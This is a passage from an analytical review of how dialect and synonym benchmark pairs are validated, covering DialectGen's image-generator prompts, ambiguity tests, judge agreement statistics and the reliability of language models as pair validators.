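The removal also limits what the result covers. A drop in *DialectGen* measures how much a speaker loses by using a local name for something that also has an American name, not how well generators serve Singaporeans or Indians who ask for pictures of their own food, clothes and festivals. Generators may do worse on those requests because such things are less common in the training data, but they may do better on some of them. English speakers everywhere call the thin South Indian pancake a dosa, so a generator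 learns that word from every English caption for the dish. Captions for eggplants use several names, and probably only a small share use "brinjal".

A test of culture-specific words needs a different design. People from the culture could judge pictures of a dosa directly, or a researcher could compare the word with a description such as "a thin, crisp rice and lentil pancake". That comparison would be uneven, because the description specifies what the dish looks like and the name doesn't.

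### When a language model picks the synonyms

People chose each SAE equivalent in *DialectGen*. Kostić and colleagues instead used a language model to choose synonyms, which let them rewrite thousands of questions. They tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD requires finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 135 open-ended questions about 20 medical cases, and another model scores the answers for each case out of 50.

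Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrote the text under instructions to replace words with suitable synonyms while preserving the meaning and the technical terms. On SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. For the versions with rearranged sentences, a program that analyzes grammar identified the parts of each sentence, and Llama reordered them, for example by changing active voice to passive.

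| Test | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percentage points of accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (points of F1, the overlap with the right answer) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract understanding of grammar. That conclusion holds only if the synonyms preserved the meaning, and their own example from MMLU makes this doubtful.

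The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's view that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". Llama changed five words in the question and reworded all four answers. "Homeostatic regulation" became "Equilibrium regulation", "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing", "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit", and the right answer became "Ladder of necessities". At least three of the original answers are technical terms in psychology, which Llama was instructed to keep.

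"Ladder of necessities" is arguably the same answer as "hierarchy of needs". A ladder has higher and lower rungs, "necessities" is close to "needs", and none of the other options suggests that some motives come before others. Someone who understood Maslow's theory could probably work it out. A model that got the original right only by linking "Maslow" with the phrase "hierarchy of needs" might fail, which would show how shallow its knowledge was.

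The case against treating the two versions as equivalent is stronger. Replacing the words in a theory's name with synonyms doesn't produce another name for the theory, and the rewrite changes the wrong answers too. A student who knows expectancy-value theory can rule it out, but may not recognize it as "Anticipation-benefit". The student now has to guess which theory each odd phrase refers to before answering the original question. This is harder, and a person could fail for the same reasons as a model.

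Kostić and colleagues don't report that people checked the rewritten questions. Giving both versions to psychology students and others who know the subjects would help show how much of the models' loss comes from questions damaged by the rewriting. If people also lost about eight points, the rewriting would have made the test harder for everyone. If they lost almost nothing, the models would have a problem with the rewording that people don't.

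The results on SQuAD fit the suspicion of damage. Llama had to leave the answer unchanged there, and synonyms lowered the score by only 0.66 points more than rearranged sentences did. But SQuAD also gives the model a passage to read, so the unchanged answers may not be the reason for the small difference. The two kinds of rewriting also differ in how much they change. In the MMLU example, the rearranged version leaves all four answers unchanged. Some of the gap between 7.72 and 1.64 may reflect larger edits.

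Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but a model that does little better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost 0.9 points. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, scored 86.1% and lost 9.7 points, about 16% of its lead over guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8% and lost 8.1 points, about 21% of its lead, so it lost more than GPT-OSS-120b by this measure. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less even without adjusting for guessing.

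Flawed synonyms matter less for comparing models with each other. All 23 models answered the same rewritten questions, and their order on MMLU hardly changed. The rank correlation between the original and rewritten versions was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Errors from flawed synonyms can't cancel out in this way when someone cites the 7.72-point drop as the effect of changing words without changing the meaning.

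Llama had to list every substitution it made, so people who know each subject could check the lists and mark the substitutions that altered a name, a technical term or the right answer. Recalculating the loss without those questions would give a better estimate.

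## When a prompt has a second reading

A dialect word can match its standard partner in the sense the researcher intends and still make a bad pair. To a British reader, "a woman playing football" and "a woman playing soccer" describe the same scene, but most Americans would take the first prompt to mean American football. The third premise therefore requires that neither prompt has another reasonable reading.

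### Ambiguity, polysemy and vagueness

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Bat" can mean an animal or a stick for hitting balls. When the meanings are related, as in "a healthy dog" and "a healthy diet", linguists usually call the word polysemous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats polysemy as ambiguity between closely related meanings, and notes that many cognitive linguists see no principled way to separate the two. The distinction hardly matters for prompt pairs, because a generator can pick the wrong sense in either case. Zhou and colleagues call a dialect word polysemous if it also has a standard sense, whether or not the two senses are related.

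A word with one meaning can still be vague. For example, nobody can say exactly when a house becomes "old". Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, describes vagueness as uncertainty about what a term's meaning is, and ambiguity as uncertainty about which meaning goes with a form. A word can also leave a detail open, as "aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. Vagueness and open details do little harm in a prompt pair because both prompts usually share them. "A squid on a counter" and "a sotong on a counter" both leave open whether the squid is raw or cooked. A second sense can do more harm because it usually belongs to only one of the two words.

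A standard test for ambiguity, called conjunction reduction, merges two sentences so that the word being tested appears only once. "The colours are light" and "the feathers are light" are both fine, but "the colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd, because "light" has to mean "pale" and "not heavy" at once. For "whip", one could try "the jockey and the chauffeur polished their whips", where the chauffeur's whip is a car.

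The test depends on delicate judgments. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a dissertation "thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, while "still thought provoking although yellowed with age" sounds fine. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* concludes that such tests may be much harder to carry out than people had thought. Dialect adds another difficulty, because anyone who doesn't know both senses of "whip" will miss the joke and assume that the chauffeur also rides.

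### Two senses, one reading

A sentence can be unambiguous even when one of its words has two senses. "Duck" can be a bird or a movement, but only the movement fits "I want to see you duck". Some readings are grammatically possible but occur to nobody. For example, "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that it is the same person each time.

For each *DialectGen* pair, Zhou and colleagues asked two dialect speakers whether the dialect prompt had "a reasonable alternative interpretation" in Standard American English (SAE), and kept the pair only if both said no. They asked no matching question about the standard prompt, although that can be the ambiguous one, as when an American takes "red packet" to mean ketchup.

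The judges' instructions included two worked examples. "A man driving his whip" counts as unambiguous because a leather whip can't be driven, while "a woman playing football" counts as ambiguous because she could be playing American football. Two careful judges would probably agree on both. Context can also make the meaning of "football" clear, as in the published prompt "a football with black spots".

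A British reader and an American reader can each be certain what "a woman playing football" means, yet have different sports in mind. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) separates a single reader's indecision from disagreement between readers, and "football" can produce disagreement without indecision. The generator accepts prompts from both groups and usually has no information about who is writing, so it has to allow for both readings.

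"A guy feeling blur at the front of the class" is harder to judge. In Singapore, "blur" means confused. Standard English uses the word only as a noun or a verb, so a strict judge would say that the prompt has no standard reading. A more forgiving judge might take it as a slip for "feeling blurry", or even "feeling blue", and call it ambiguous. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model translate the prompt into standard English, it produced "a blurry guy at the front of the class", and the generator then blurred the man. Two careful judges could easily disagree unless the instructions state whether to count readings that require correcting the grammar. It seems better not to count them. Otherwise judges could treat almost any unfamiliar dialect word as a misprint, and they would have to reject prompts that Singaporeans find clear.

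Readers should agree that "brand new kicks" means sneakers, since a kick with the foot can't be brand new. Oddly, the published data mark "kicks" as a word with no other standard sense. That doesn't matter for "brand new kicks", but the same set contains "dirty kicks", which could also describe fouls in a fight.

Other pairs in the data are more doubtful. Of the first 100, 64 use a dialect word that is labeled as having a standard sense too. By a rough count, at least 15 of those 64 dialect prompts make sense in standard English, but with an unintended meaning. "An old crib" is meant to describe an old house, "dirty glass" a dirty mirror, and "a broken piece" a broken gun. Two judges apparently decided that none of these had another reasonable reading. Yet the data set also contains "a vintage crib for infants" and "a broken piece of pottery" as examples of the standard senses.

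An experiment with text helps explain how judges can miss a second reading. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. One pair was "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Four of nine people saw a contradiction and five did not, because John and Anna might each be married to someone else. When the first statement said that they were married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction.

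Agreement on the ambiguous items was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.67 once the wording was clear. But when Liu and colleagues showed people the possible readings and asked whether each was plausible, they accepted the true ones 96.7% of the time. People can recognize a second reading more easily than they can come up with it, so it may help to ask the judges directly whether "an old crib" could be an old baby's bed. However, people also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, slightly distorted paraphrases, so this question would probably lead judges to reject some good pairs.

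### What to do with ambiguous pairs

A model that draws American football for "a woman playing football" has chosen a valid reading of the prompt, but it will lose most of its marks. So will a model that draws bread dough for "bags of dough". Image models often default to a word's most common sense, according to *Follow the Flow* (2025). In an example from *DiverseFlow* (2025), a user who wants a picture of a boxer, meaning the athlete, may get the breed of dog. DALL-E Mini's failure on "a man driving his whip" is different, because the rest of that prompt rules out the leather whip.

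Even a modest number of ambiguous pairs could noticeably raise the average drop in score. If a generator drew the wrong sense for 15 of every 100 prompts, and each of those pictures lost 60% of its score, those pairs would add nine percentage points to the average drop. The measured drop for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on concise African American English prompts was 19.51%. These assumptions may be too harsh, but they show why the published figure is hard to interpret without a stricter check.

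Ambiguous pairs also distort comparisons between dialects. "Brinjal" has no other meaning in standard English, while "crib", "piece" and "dough" all do. A dialect that gives new meanings to common words would seem harder for a generator than it is.

However, a benchmark that removes all such prompts may understate how much trouble dialect speakers have. A British user who asks for "a woman playing football" and gets a quarterback can't use the picture, even if the generator's reading was defensible. Zhou and colleagues report a single rejection rate for their questions about meaning and ambiguity together, so the number of prompts lost to ambiguity is unknown.

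People misunderstand dialect speakers too, sometimes with serious consequences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported on a test in which 27 of the city's court reporters transcribed and paraphrased sentences in African American English. About 40% of the transcribed sentences contained a mistake, and 67% of the attempted paraphrases were inaccurate. Both figures count errors by sentence, so they don't show how often a second word sense was responsible.

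Warren Demesme told police in Louisiana, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dawg" is a common form of address in African American English. In 2017 the state's supreme court refused to hear his appeal without explaining why, according to the ABA Journal's *Did suspect ask for a 'lawyer dog' or a 'lawyer, dawg'?*. Justice Scott Crichton wrote a separate opinion, published by FindLaw, calling the request "ambiguous and equivocal", so in his view the police did not have to stop the interview. By the standard of the "whip" example, the request has only one reasonable reading, since a dog can't be a lawyer. If researchers dropped every prompt that some standard speaker might call ambiguous, they would miss misunderstandings of this kind.

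Researchers can attribute a failure to a word only if the prompt has a single correct answer. A low score for the football picture shows that the generator failed to understand "football" only if soccer was the one right thing to draw. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the generator doesn't know the dialect sense or just prefers the standard one, however many prompts they test. This seems a good reason to keep ambiguous pairs out of the main score, but not to throw them away.

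A better design would put the ambiguous pairs in a separate set and count how often each reading appears. For "a woman playing football", raters could mark each of 50 pictures as soccer, American football, both or neither. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* with 171 words such as "palm" and "trunk". They made 50 pictures per word with each of 11 image models and asked people which senses appeared.

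The category "both" is necessary because image models sometimes draw two senses of a word in one picture. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) suggests this happens because the model represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings, and a picture has room for all of them, while a text model has to choose one next word at a time.

People are probably still needed to count the senses a picture shows. Kaskov and colleagues used a model as an automatic judge, and it agreed with the human raters about 92% of the time on whether a picture showed more than one sense. But the raters found only one sense or none in about 95% of pictures, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with them more often. The raters reached no consensus on about one picture in ten.

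No count is obviously right, because English speakers differ over what "football" means. The researcher can make the counts informative by adding a clue to the prompt. Suppose 5 of 50 pictures show soccer for "a woman playing football", and 45 of 50 do for "a woman in Leeds playing football". The generator has then learned the British sense but defaults to the American one. If the second count is also 5, the generator probably hasn't learned the British sense, or can't use the clue.

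Such defaults tend to follow the training data. *DIMCIM* (2025) measured how often image models produced particular details that a prompt left open, such as whether a bowl was ceramic or wooden. These rates had a correlation of 0.85 with how often the details appeared in a large set of training images.

In *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022), a language model clarified ambiguous prompts by asking the user a question or suggesting several possible scenes, and the researchers then scored the picture against what the user had intended. This suits a conversational assistant, but it measures the whole exchange, so it can't isolate the image model's response to one word.

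### The 432 prompts in the standard sense

*DialectGen* includes 432 extra prompts that use dialect words in their Standard American English sense, such as "a baby sleeping in a crib" and "kneading dough on a table". A model that applies the dialect sense everywhere will do badly on these prompts, which don't count toward the dialect scores.

Zhou and colleagues produced such a model by retraining part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They changed its text encoder, which converts a prompt into the numbers that guide the picture. In the simplest version, called Dialect Learning, they pushed the encoder's output for a dialect prompt toward the original encoder's output for the standard prompt. The quantity they minimized was the average over all pairs of

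1 − cos(new encoder's output for the dialect prompt, original encoder's output for the standard prompt).

The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds nothing to the loss. The encoder learns to produce for "a parked whip" what it used to produce for "a parked car", and nothing in the formula penalizes it for reading "whip" as "car" in every prompt.

The group then tried two additions. The first, called KL regularization, kept the encoder's treatment of ordinary captions close to the original. The second, called Polysemy Control, penalized any change in its output for the SAE-sense prompts. These are the VQAScores, out of 100, with the ordinary captions coming from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs:

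| Training | Dialect prompts | SAE-sense prompts | Ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.80 | 72.84 | 75.49 |
| Dialect Learning | 78.02 | 46.30 | 67.14 |
| Dialect Learning and KL regularization | 78.12 | 53.41 | 71.69 |
| Both additions | 77.68 | 71.17 | 74.80 |

Dialect Learning greatly improved the scores on dialect prompts but lowered the score on SAE-sense prompts by 26.5 points. The score on ordinary captions also fell, by 8.4 points, so some of the loss was general, but the remaining 18 or so points seem specific to the ambiguous words. With both additions, nearly all of the loss disappeared and the dialect scores hardly changed. The encoder can therefore keep both senses of a word and distinguish them by context. Retraining the encoder alone worked, which also suggests that the original failures arise there.

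These scores come from a small test. The group held back 10% of its data for testing, which leaves about 43 SAE-sense prompts, and used 50 ordinary captions. The 26.5-point fall is too large to dismiss because of the small sample, but the remaining gap between 71.17 and 72.84 means little.

Zhou and colleagues also don't say whether they kept all the prompts for each word on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the encoder may have been trained on "a leather whip on a table" and then tested on "a whip hanging on the wall". The recovery would then show that the encoder can retain senses it was trained on, but would be weaker evidence about other words. "Kicks" has no SAE-sense prompts, so a model's score wouldn't drop if it started drawing sneakers for "a dancer practicing high kicks".

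The 432 prompts are also mostly clear cases, where the context points to the standard sense, and they don't cover prompts that fit both senses. "A second-hand whip" is one of the dialect pairs, so an encoder trained on it learns to treat the phrase as a request for a car. Someone who wanted a used riding whip would get a picture of a car, and neither the dialect score nor the SAE-sense score would reflect the error. Counting how many images show each sense for such prompts, before and after retraining, would show the change.

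## How people check the pairs

A program can catch a stray word in a prompt pair, but it takes someone who knows the word "brinjal" to decide whether "a man selling brinjal" means the same as "a man selling eggplant" and whether it could mean anything else. The second and third premises therefore depend on pair validation, in which people judge the prompts before anyone tests a model.

### How the DialectGen judges worked

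Zhou and colleagues recruited their judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Applicants named their dialect and then took a ten-item quiz adapted from one made for *Multi-VALUE*. Each item showed a sentence from some variety of English next to its SAE equivalent, such as "It's only five mile away" next to "It's only five miles away", and asked whether the applicant's own variety allowed the first sentence. The quiz matched each person to at most one dialect, and the group accepted only people whose match was the dialect they had claimed. This should have kept out most of those who named a dialect just to get the work.

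Seventeen people qualified, six from Asia, eight from North America and three from Europe. The group doesn't report how many judged each dialect, but with five dialects, the average is between three and four. Judges could check as many pairs as they liked, so one or two people may have decided most of the pairs in a dialect.

The judges saw the dialect prompt and the SAE prompt side by side. Besides the question about ambiguity, they were asked whether the dialect prompt made sense in the dialect and matched the SAE prompt in meaning. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Two judges worked independently on each pair, and both had to answer "Yes" about meaning and "No" about ambiguity for the pair to be kept, so a single "I don't know" removed it.

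The judges rejected 1,176 of the 3,276 pairs (35.9%). Zhou and colleagues estimated that each judgment took about 12 seconds, for a total of 21.84 hours and $327.60 at $15 an hour. That total is exactly 3,276 pairs times two judges times 12 seconds, so it does not measure how long the judges actually spent. Judges had no time limit, and the instructions invited them to use outside sources. Twelve seconds is enough to approve "a parked whip", but hardly enough to look up an unfamiliar word or search for a second reading.

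The meaning question also combines two questions. A judge might answer "No" because no Singaporean would say the sentence, or because Singaporeans would say it but mean something else. A researcher would fix the sentence in the first case and choose a different SAE word in the second, but a "No" doesn't show which case applies.

### What the judges could know

The task depends on knowing a dialect's words, but the quiz tests only grammar. Applicants were told to ignore whether they had seen a sentence before and whether it was meaningful. That is a sensible way to test grammar, but it gives no evidence that a person knows the dialect's vocabulary, which can vary a lot between speakers. Indian English borrows from many languages, and a speaker from Kerala may not know every word that a speaker from Punjab uses. The Indian English words in *DialectGen* include "matha" for a monastery and "dai"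 for a midwife.

A judge who doesn't know the word "dai" can choose "I don't know", which removes a good pair from the benchmark. But the judge can also guess the meaning and approve the pair, because the screen shows "the dai" beside "the midwife". If the researchers had misread the dictionary and written "the nurse", the same judge could easily have approved that too. Showing judges only the dialect prompt and asking what it describes would prevent this.

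The ambiguity question asks dialect speakers to predict how SAE readers would understand a prompt. Most speakers of African American and Chicano English also read and hear SAE every day, so they are in a good position to answer. But a judge in Singapore or India may have learned a standard English closer to British English and may miss an American meaning.

Knowing the intended sense also makes other senses harder to notice. The published *DialectGen* data pairs "a purple drop" with the SAE prompt "a purple convertible car". A judge who sees the SAE prompt already knows that "drop" means a car, while an American who had never heard the word used that way would picture a drop of purple liquid.

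A better test for ambiguity would be to show only the dialect prompt to SAE speakers who don't speak the dialect. The prompt is ambiguous if several of them describe a purple liquid, but not if they are baffled or work out the right meaning from the context.

### What a second judge adds

Requiring two judges to agree is the best feature of the DialectGen procedure, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 70% of the proposed pairs are good, and that each judge approves 90% of the good pairs and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, one judge would approve 630 good pairs and 60 bad ones, so 8.7% of the benchmark would be bad. If a second judge, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, must also approve each pair, 567 good pairs and 12 bad ones would remain, reducing the bad share to 2.1%.

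The table adds two rules that use three judges, under the same assumptions.

| Rule for keeping a pair | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| One judge approves | 90.0% | 8.7% |
| Both of two judges approve | 81.0% | 2.1% |
| At least two of three judges approve | 97.2% | 4.4% |
| All three judges approve | 72.9% | 0.5% |

A strict rule rejects some good pairs. If two judges must both approve a pair, 421 of the 1,000 pairs are rejected, and 133 of those are good. These good pairs probably aren't a random sample, because a judge is more likely to doubt a good pair if the dialect word is rare or known only in one region. Generators probably do worst on such words, so a strict rule may make the benchmark somewhat too easy, even though it removes more bad pairs.

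The assumption of independent mistakes is more doubtful. Two judges who see the same screen, with the same SAE prompt giving away the answer, will tend to miss the same second readings. Suppose that when the first judge wrongly approves a pair, the second does so half the time instead of a fifth. The final set then contains 30 bad pairs out of 597, or 5.0%. A second judge still helps, but much less than if their mistakes were independent. Changing what the judges see would probably help more than adding a third judge who sees the same screen.

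### What bad pairs do to the result

Suppose that a dialect word really lowers a generator's score by 20%, and that 10% of the pairs are invalid because the dialect prompt means something else. The generator draws that other thing and loses 80% of its score on those pairs. The measured drop is then

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

Nearly a quarter of the measured drop would come from the faulty pairs. If the score fell by only 60% on those pairs, the measured drop would be 24%.

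Pairs with an odd SAE prompt, such as "me and my large friends", can instead hide a loss. If all the invalid pairs were like that and showed no drop, the measured drop would be 18%. With an unknown number of bad pairs, the measured drop could therefore be too large or too small, although the most common fault in the published data seems to be a second reading in standard English, which inflates the drop.

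Invalid pairs can explain a small drop in score much more easily than a large one. *DialectGen* reports that the VQAScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell by 42.15% on concise Indian English prompts. If each invalid pair lost 80% of its score, more than half of the Indian English pairs would have to be invalid to produce that drop alone, which is hard to believe. The paper also reports a drop of 3.58% for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on concise British prompts, and at the same loss per pair, four or five invalid pairs in a hundred could cause all of it. We can safely conclude that Indian English words caused trouble for the older generators, but whether we can conclude that British words caused any for DALL-E 3 depends on how carefully the judges checked the pairs.

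### Measuring agreement

Zhou and colleagues report that the two judges rejected 35.9% of the pairs, but not how often they agreed. We can learn very little about the judges from the rejection rate alone. They could have agreed on every pair, but the rate would be almost the same if each had approved 80% of the pairs at random, since both would then have approved 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them. The judges surely did better than that, but only their individual answers could show it.

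The simplest measure is the percentage of pairs on which two judges give the same answer. This can be high by luck. Two judges who each approve 80% of pairs at random will agree on 68% of them, because both approve 64% and both reject 4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge gives each answer, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

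Kappa is 0 for judges who agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 for judges who always agree. It compares the same two judges on every item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of judges and with missing answers. It suits a study like DialectGen better than kappa because different people judged different pairs.

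Both measures are hard to interpret when most pairs are good. The invented judges above approve 90% of good pairs and 20% of bad ones. If 70% of the pairs are good, they agree on 77.8% of them and kappa is 0.48. If the researchers write better prompts, so that 95% of the pairs are good, the same judges agree on 81.3% but kappa falls to 0.20. It falls because most of the rejections are now mistakes about good pairs, and the two judges seldom make the same mistake. Krippendorff's alpha would fall in the same way. A low value can therefore come from poor judges or from good pairs, and a researcher who publishes only kappa may be penalized for writing careful prompts.

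Tang and Qu split the roughly twenty people who judged each BLiMP grammar pair into random halves and compared how strongly each half supported the label. The rank correlation between the halves was only 0.54, and it was 0.45 for a Quebec French set with twelve native speakers per pair. People supported the label for most pairs, so there was little real variation between pairs for the halves to agree on.

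Measuring judges' accuracy separately on good and bad pairs is more informative. A researcher can mix in some deliberately wrong pairs, such as "a sotong on a counter" with "an octopus on a counter". If judges approve 20 of 100 of these, the estimated error rate is 20%, give or take about four points. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the true rate is probably higher. The estimate still measures how often judges approve bad pairs, which is what matters for the benchmark, and its meaning doesn't depend on the share of good pairs.

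### When rewrites lose the question

Studies that rewrite whole prompts need validation even more because they change more words. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked their rewrites in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* and reported an unfavorable result. They used a program to rewrite questions from six tests in the style of English as a second language (ESL) learners. Its rules simplify sentences, drop articles, and change word order and word choice, with a version for each of eight first languages, including Arabic and Spanish. The researchers treat the rewrites as artificial stress tests and do not claim they represent how any community writes.

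The group checked 45 questions in all eight versions, for a total of 360 rewrites. Two members of the research team compared each rewrite with the original and judged whether it kept the meaning and the information needed for the task, and a third settled disagreements. A rewrite counted as preserving the core content only if it kept both. Depending on the version, between 60.0% and 73.3% of the rewrites met this standard.

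The group also tested the same 45 questions with random typing errors at three rates. At the lowest rate, 88.3% kept their core content, and at the highest, which the group calls a severe stress test, 63.3% did. Rules meant to preserve the meaning thus did about as much damage as the heaviest typing errors. The differences between the eight versions are less reliable because some tests contributed only five questions, so one failed question from such a test moves a version's average by more than three points.

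The scores in the main experiment include the damaged rewrites. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 96.8% of the original problems correctly and between 71.7% and 87.4% of the rewritten ones, depending on the version, for an average loss of about 20 points. If the math problems lost their core content as often as the sample as a whole, between a quarter and two fifths of them were damaged. That damage could account for all of the loss or only part of it, since a model can sometimes answer a damaged question correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to everything the rewriting did, including any damage to the task, rather than to wording alone.

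An average rating can hide this sort of damage. The dialect translations that Gupta and colleagues used averaged 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness, but they would still have reached that average if a tenth had received the lowest possible rating and the rest had averaged 6.6. For a benchmark, the number of failed items is more useful than the quality of the typical item.

A study also has to decide what to do with pairs that fail the check. Keeping them, as in the second-language study, leaves their effect mixed into the scores. Discarding them, as in DialectGen, may remove the hardest words. Repairing them takes more work but keeps the word in the study. "Me and my large friends" could become "me and my large group of friends" and go back to the judges. For text questions, an editor could restore the missing number or technical term, and a judge who hadn't seen the earlier version could check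 the result.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and, for many dialects, hard to find, so a language model would be a useful substitute if it could check pairs reliably. The best evidence on this comes from grammar pairs. Tang and Qu used the 348 validated pairs of BLiMP and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, two sets for which every individual human judgment is public. They called a pair's label unsupported unless a majority of the judges agreed with it. A good validator should find the 19 such pairs in BLiMP, already mentioned, and the 112 in the French set.

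Three commercial models judged the pairs: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each one chose the more natural sentence in every pair and, in a separate run, rated each sentence alone from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu counted each model's choices and ratings as separate validators, which made six, and used the majority of the three models' choices as a seventh. For comparison, they drew random panels of one, three and five people from the human judges, and scored the panels and the models against the remaining judges.

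In these BLiMP results, the last column gives the share of pairs on which a validator agreed with the majority of the other judges.

| Validator | Unsupported pairs found | Agreement with the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 86.9% |
| Three people | 46% | 91.9% |
| Five people | 44% | 93.4% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 9% to 20% | 93.7% to 95.3% |
| Models rating each sentence | 38% to 52% | 81.2% to 90.1% |

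When the models chose a sentence, they agreed with the human majority more often than five people did, but they found less than half as many of the unsupported pairs as one person did. Only 5.5% of the BLiMP pairs are unsupported, so a validator that approved every pair without reading it would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time. The models' choices were close to this, nearly always matching the benchmark's label, including when people's choices didn't.

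Rating the sentences separately found more unsupported pairs, but it also raised many false alarms. Across the two sets, the validators that used this method rejected between 5.4% and 23.2% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the people had supported. The F1 score combines the share of unsupported pairs found with the share of alarms that were right. By this measure, six of the seven validators did worse than one person on BLiMP. The best, Gemini's ratings, scored 0.254, against 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for three. BLiMP had only 19 unsupported pairs, so the gap between Gemini and the three people could be due to chance. On the French set, which has many more unsupported pairs, the best validator again fell between one person and three. Models that were shown the label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it did about as well as one person at best.

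Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 as a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human judges. As Tang and Qu describe it, the test checks whether the model aligns with a group of people at least as well as a member of the group aligns with the rest. That standard is reasonable when the answers vary, but when nearly every pair is good, a model could probably meet it by approving almost everything, as the sentence-choosing models nearly did. For pair validation, it seems necessary to apply the same comparison to the bad pairs alone.

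### Filtering that favors the models

Tang and Qu found that missed errors were not random, which makes them more harmful. They gave the same pairs to ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and counted how often each model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Among pairs whose label people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings had rejected than on those they had approved. Accuracy was lower on the rejected pairs for all 70 combinations of a tested model and a validator.

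Some of this is expected, since a pair that any judge doubts may be hard. Pairs that one person rejected but the other judges supported were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points, but the gap was larger for all seven validators. Strict human checking therefore also makes a benchmark easier, as the discarded good pairs in the invented example suggested, and using a language model makes the problem worse.

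Removing every pair that Gemini's ratings rejected raised the tested models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. On the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had unsupported labels, and missed 27 others with unsupported labels. All ten models scored higher on this filtered set than on one filtered by people, by an average of 3.4 points. On BLiMP, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the models' average score was the same with either filter. The order of the models hardly changed on either set, so a benchmark filtered by Gemini's ratings would still rank models properly, but it would make all of them look closer to native speakers than they are.

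Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs after fixing every prompt and criterion in advance. The rejected pairs were again harder for the models, by 13.4 points, and removing them raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The differences from human filtering were less clear in Dutch.

One likely explanation for the errors that validators and tested models share is that they learned from similar text. In the French set, eleven of twelve Quebec judges preferred a sentence with "copinages" to the same sentence with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven validators rejected that pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the sentence that the people chose. Filtering the set with any of those six validators would have removed this failure from the results. The experiment shows that validators and tested models share such errors, but it doesn't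 show why.

### From grammar to synonyms

Tang and Qu tested grammar pairs, where the judge picks the more acceptable of two sentences. In a dialect pair, both prompts are acceptable, and the judge has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Tang and Qu did not measure how well language models do this, so applying their finding to dialect pairs is an inference.

The main reason to expect the same bias is that language models have gaps in dialect vocabulary, and image generators probably have similar gaps. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to translate prompts into SAE, one changed "a photo of the matha" to "a photo of the math", treating the word as a typing error. Another prompt came back with "dai" untranslated. A validator that treats "matha" as a misspelling may reject the pair. If image generators also fail on "matha", the benchmark would then lose an item that exposes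 the failure.

The bias may be smaller, though. A validator sees both prompts, and "a photo of the monastery" gives it a strong hint about "matha". Zhou and colleagues also note that language models can often translate single dialect sentences accurately, so a validator may know many words that a generator doesn't. In the grammar study, the validators and the tested systems were all language models. An image generator whose text encoder learned from picture captions is less closely related to Gemini or Claude, so its mistakes may overlap less with theirs. The bias seems most likely when language models validate synonym pairs used to test other language models, as in the multiple-choice questions of Kostić and colleagues.

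A validator might also make the opposite mistake, approving "dicky" next to "car trunk" on the assumption that whoever wrote the pair knew the word. The human judge had the same problem with "dai". In the grammar study, models shown the intended label were no more willing to approve bad pairs than when they chose a sentence. With the label shown, they found 28% to 40% of the unsupported pairs in BLiMP. But a model can check a grammar label against what it has learned of the language, which it can't do for the meaning of an unknown word.

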